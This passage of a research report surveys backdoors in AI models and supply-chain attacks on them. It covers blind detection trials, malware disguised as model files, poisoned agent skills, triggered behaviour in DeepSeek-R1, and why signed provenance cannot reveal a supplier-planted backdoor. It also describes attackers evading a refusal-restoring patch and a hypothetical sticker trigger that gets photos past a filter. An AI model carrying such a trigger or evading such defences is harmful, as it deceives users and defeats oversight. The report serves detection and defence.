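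Mathematics scores are also a poor measure of the most likely side effect, which is that the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Huo and colleagues chose the strength of the push partly by measuring attack success with a known trigger. A real defender couldn't do this, but the same setting then helped with other backdoors and models.

An attacker who expects the patch can train the adapter to preserve the base model's refusal direction. This lowered the patch's average relative reduction in attack success from 55.6% to 21.5%. The patch also has no obvious use against a backdoored retriever or encoder that feeds false information to the model, because the resulting requests don't have to look harmful.

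### Blind trials

Researchers who test a detector on backdoors they planted know the answers, and may adjust the detector until it works. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, prevented this by testing detectors on hidden models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Competing teams received some of these models to train their detectors, then submitted software that ran on the hidden models without an internet connection, so no team member could examine a hidden model by hand.

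Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger, but that it required a lot of computation. Weight scans were fast and worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. This agrees with the drop Lelle found between the two sizes of Qwen model. Detectors also needed substantial rework to move between domains, such as from images to text.

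False alarms were a problem throughout, because a badly trained model can resemble a backdoored one. Models also learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. To reduce the confusion, the testers made their models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could. This made the results easier to interpret but probably made the task easier than screening models from a public repository.

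The programme provides much less evidence about large language models. The three rounds on them contained 194 models, about 1% of the total, and one round had only 12 test models. Reese and colleagues consider the older detection methods obsolete for these models. Microsoft's later results are more encouraging, at least for backdoors with a fixed output. Reese and colleagues also regard completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem, and warn that repairing a clean model makes it worse for no benefit. The test items were individual models, so the competition did not measure how well anyone can find the compromised part of a composed system.

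The trading firm Jane Street ran a public puzzle with backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. Contestants received the full weights and could query the models and read their activations. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the contestant zxsimon describes first sending the models a wide range of prompts automatically, and lists this among the approaches that didn't quite work. Contestants knew that all three models had backdoors, so the puzzle tests whether people can recover a trigger but doesn't measure false alarms.

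## What has been observed in public model repositories and deployed systems

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Outside the laboratory, there is good data on how often developers reuse other people's components, but much poorer data on how often those components are malicious.

### How much developers reuse

Ji and colleagues searched GitHub for machine learning projects active in 2016. Of the 16,167 they found, 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five popular pretrained image models.

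No recent figure is directly comparable, but reuse has clearly grown. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face. Many contain modified versions of other models. Constellation Research (2026) quotes Hugging Face figures of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models. Users added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Lelle puts the number of shared LoRA adapters in the hundreds of thousands.

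*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original, so a user of such a model may depend on three different suppliers.

Developers also use models that a scanner has flagged. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 models listed as unsafe in a public database run by the security company Protect AI. They found 3,757 of the models in use across more than 5,000 repositories.

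A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. One text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads was flagged because opening its file could run arbitrary code, but many harmless models use the same file format.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for common patterns in 1,156 program files that use flagged models. None of the patterns they found included a check of the model's origin. Their method could miss checks that only a few developers make, and some companies may check models before anyone writes the code that uses them.

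### Malicious code in model files

Most documented attacks through model repositories use ordinary malware. Many models come in pickle, a Python file format that can contain code that runs while the file loads. The attack can therefore happen before the model processes any input.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) gives totals for a scanner that looks for dangerous features in files. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) and Ali and Case's *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) instead describe running models and observing what they did to the computer.

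| Scan | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, up to April 2025 | 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious features |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 Hugging Face models | 23 malicious models |
| Ali and Case, uploads from March to May 2026 | 105,000 Hugging Face models | 41 malicious models |
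| The same | 40,000 models on ModelScope and Kaggle | None |

The first scan flagged 3.7 models for every 100 repositories it covered, while the other two ran Hugging Face models and found malicious behaviour in 0.03% and 0.04% of them. Most of this hundredfold difference probably arises because the first scan counted files that could be dangerous, while the other two counted files that did something harmful. The other two may have missed some attacks, because malicious code can stay inactive until it receives a particular input.

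Ali and Case also ran four existing scanners on their 41 malicious models, and the scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of them. The sample included only models that the researchers' own tool had already caught, so the scanners' true detection rates may differ.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository presented as a Qwen2 language model. It contained no model weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte file that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days, while the site's scanners either reported no problem or had not finished. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) reports another repository, whose files had the usual names for LoRA weights but, when opened, ran code that searched the computer for sensitive files and contacted outside servers. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes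 an earlier case, known as "nullifAI", in which manipulated models also gave attackers remote access.

The fake Qwen2 model was not stealthy in any sense used for backdoors. It could not answer a single question, so asking it one would have exposed it, but that required loading the file, which started the attack.

A model can also come with separate program files that run when someone loads it. Siddiq and colleagues found such files in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total. One code checker reported weaknesses in 7.7% of these repositories, but 78% of its findings were uses of the routine programming command "assert", which are signs of careless programming rather than an attack.

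### Poisoned tools and agent skills

Attackers can also target an agent through its tools and skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A malicious skill can run harmful code on the user's computer or contain text that causes the agent to do something harmful. Neither attack changes the language model's weights.

According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, a group linked to North Korea inserted a malicious software package into 131 frameworks from Mastra, which developers use to build agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI supply chains (2025) mentions a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, so that people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. Both were conventional attacks on software suppliers and required no knowledge of neural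 networks.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents, including incident reports. It classifies attacks through skills and software packages separately from backdoors with triggers. The sources paired attacks with proposed safeguards in 660 cases, but only 278 of these pairings (42%) had been tested directly.

### Learned backdoors in weights

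No learned backdoor appears to have been publicly confirmed in a deployed system, apart from research demonstrations. The malware scans check for harmful program code, which a learned backdoor does not contain, so their results are not evidence either way.

Few people have searched public models for learned backdoors. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, cites an audit in which two language models examined 103 public models that the researchers had not altered. The auditors could read the weights and run the models. One auditor flagged two models, while the other flagged one and gave no verdict on the remaining 102. A flag from such an auditor only justifies further investigation.

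False alarms would add a lot of work to a search of a whole repository. In Bulut's experiments, a language model that read a summary of the weight changes wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. At that rate, screening 2.1 million clean models would produce about 46,000 false alarms. The method also requires the original model for comparison, and it found none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is probably the nearest thing to a report of a real case of a backdoor. It found that DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese language model, wrote more vulnerable code when the request contained certain politically sensitive words. These words act like triggers, but the finding does not show that anyone planted the behaviour, which could be an accidental result of training the model to handle political subjects in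 a particular way.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre states that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, but its guidance describes no real case that involved a trigger. Besides planting backdoors, poisoning can make a model biased or less accurate. A conference talk listed by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, covers a backdoor that the speakers built as a demonstration in a Cisco language model, which is part of commercial security products. They reported the backdoor to Cisco.

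### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

Suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance that a popular encoder has a learned backdoor. For the public to hear of it, the trigger has to appear, someone has to notice the odd result, an investigator has to trace it to the encoder, and someone has to publish the finding. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has, a real backdoor becomes public only about 6% of the time. After hearing nothing, this person should still think the chance of a backdoor is

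$$\frac{0.30\times0.94}{0.30\times0.94+0.70}\approx29\%.$$

If a real backdoor would become public 90% of the time, the same lack of public reports would reduce the estimate to about 4%. These numbers are invented for illustration. A lack of reports is more informative about malware in model files than about backdoors, because malware usually acts as soon as someone opens the file, and it leaves traces that a scanner can record.

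The lack of reports is evidence against backdoors that would affect many people. If a popular retriever gave bad results for every question containing the word "author", someone would probably have investigated by now. Attackers may also have little reason to use learned backdoors while malware gives them control of a computer with much less work. That would explain the lack of reports, but attackers could switch to learned backdoors as malware scanners improve.

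### What provenance records contain

Provenance is the record of where a component came from and what has happened to it. One basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. In practice, changing any part of the file changes the hash. A supplier can digitally sign the hash. A model card is the publisher's own description of a model.

A bill of materials lists the parts of a system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for the bills of materials of AI systems. For each model, the list should include the producer, version, hash and lineage (the earlier models it was made from). For the whole system, it should include the components and how data passes between them.

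Model records are often poor. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important piece of information missing or wrong. In another study, of 159,000 models, only 14% disclosed their training data.

### A signed encoder with a backdoor

Even perfect records would not reveal a backdoor that the supplier planted. Suppose the photo app's encoder comes from a company that has secretly trained it to let through any photo with a yellow sticker. The company signs the file of weights $\hat w$, producing a signature $\sigma$, and the developer checks that

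$$\text{Verify}\big(pk,\,H(\hat w),\,\sigma\big)=\text{true},$$

where $H$ computes the hash and $pk$ is the company's public key. The check succeeds because the company really did sign this file. It would succeed for any file the company signed, since the calculation doesn't involve running the encoder on a photo.

The developer's other checks succeed too:

| Check | What the developer learns |
|---|---|
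| Malware scan | The scanner found no harmful code in the file |
| Hash and signature | The company signed this file, and nobody has changed it since |
| Model card | The encoder's accuracy on clean photos |
| Bill of materials | Which version of the encoder the app contains |
| Test on clean photos | The app works when there is no sticker |

Although all of this information is correct, the sticker still gets a photo past the filter. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly warns that hashes and signatures do not cover changes made to data before publication.

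Signatures are more useful when the attacker is someone other than the supplier. Siddiq and colleagues describe three such attacks. If an attacker alters a file on its way to the developer, the signature no longer matches. If an attacker takes over the supplier's account, the signature helps only if the attacker doesn't have the signing key. An attacker can also publish an altered copy of a well-known model under another name, with a valid signature of their own, so a developer would have to know whose signature to expect.

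### Tracing a component after someone finds a problem

Provenance is most useful once someone has discovered that a component is bad. An organisation can search its bills of materials for the component's hash and find every system that contains an exact copy. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash, so finding modified copies requires lineage records.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the text classifier with 655,000 downloads in this way and found 24 models fine-tuned from it, 82 Hugging Face applications that used it, and references to it in 449 GitHub repositories. If the classifier turned out to have a backdoor, investigators could start by checking these. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used the same kind of information to build family trees from 1.86 million models.

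A search for the descendants of a backdoored model misses a larger share of them at each step if some models don't correctly name their parent model. If 80% do, the chance of tracing a descendant three steps away is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. Investigators would also have to test the descendants they found, because in experiments further training removed some backdoors and left others almost intact.

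### Official guidance and the evidence for it

The Australian guidance, last updated in March 2026, has the support of agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It recommends many precautions but leaves organisations to decide which matter most. The evidence for them depends on the threat:

| Precaution | Against malicious code in files | Against learned backdoors |
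|---|---|---|
| Use file formats that cannot run code | Blocks the usual method of attack | No effect |
| Check hashes and signatures | Detects changes made after signing | Also detects such changes, but not a backdoor from the supplier |
| Use security scanners | Four scanners caught 29% to 93% of one set of malicious models | Results vary widely with the model and the backdoor |
| Test performance before and during use | May come too late, since loading the file can start the attack | Catches backdoors that noticeably harm clean performance |
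| Fine-tune, prune or compress the model | May damage malware hidden in the weights | Results range from complete removal to almost no effect |
| Compare several independently trained models | Little relevance | Promising in one experiment with face detectors |

The agencies caution that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify". They recommend buying from reputable suppliers but warn that this does not remove all risk. That advice is sensible, but the backdoor experiments do not measure how much a supplier's reputation reduces the risk.

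Governments have given particular attention to bills of materials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in 2023 that bills of materials should include AI models. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, presents the G7 list as what organisations can reasonably expect from suppliers. In July 2026, CISA and agencies from several other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which covers software generally. The main argument for these lists is that an organisation can't replace a bad component until it knows which systems contain it.

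The Australian guidance also recommends giving software only the permissions it needs, which can limit the damage from an undetected backdoor. But such limits would not help the photo app, where the harm comes from a filter producing a wrong answer during normal operation.
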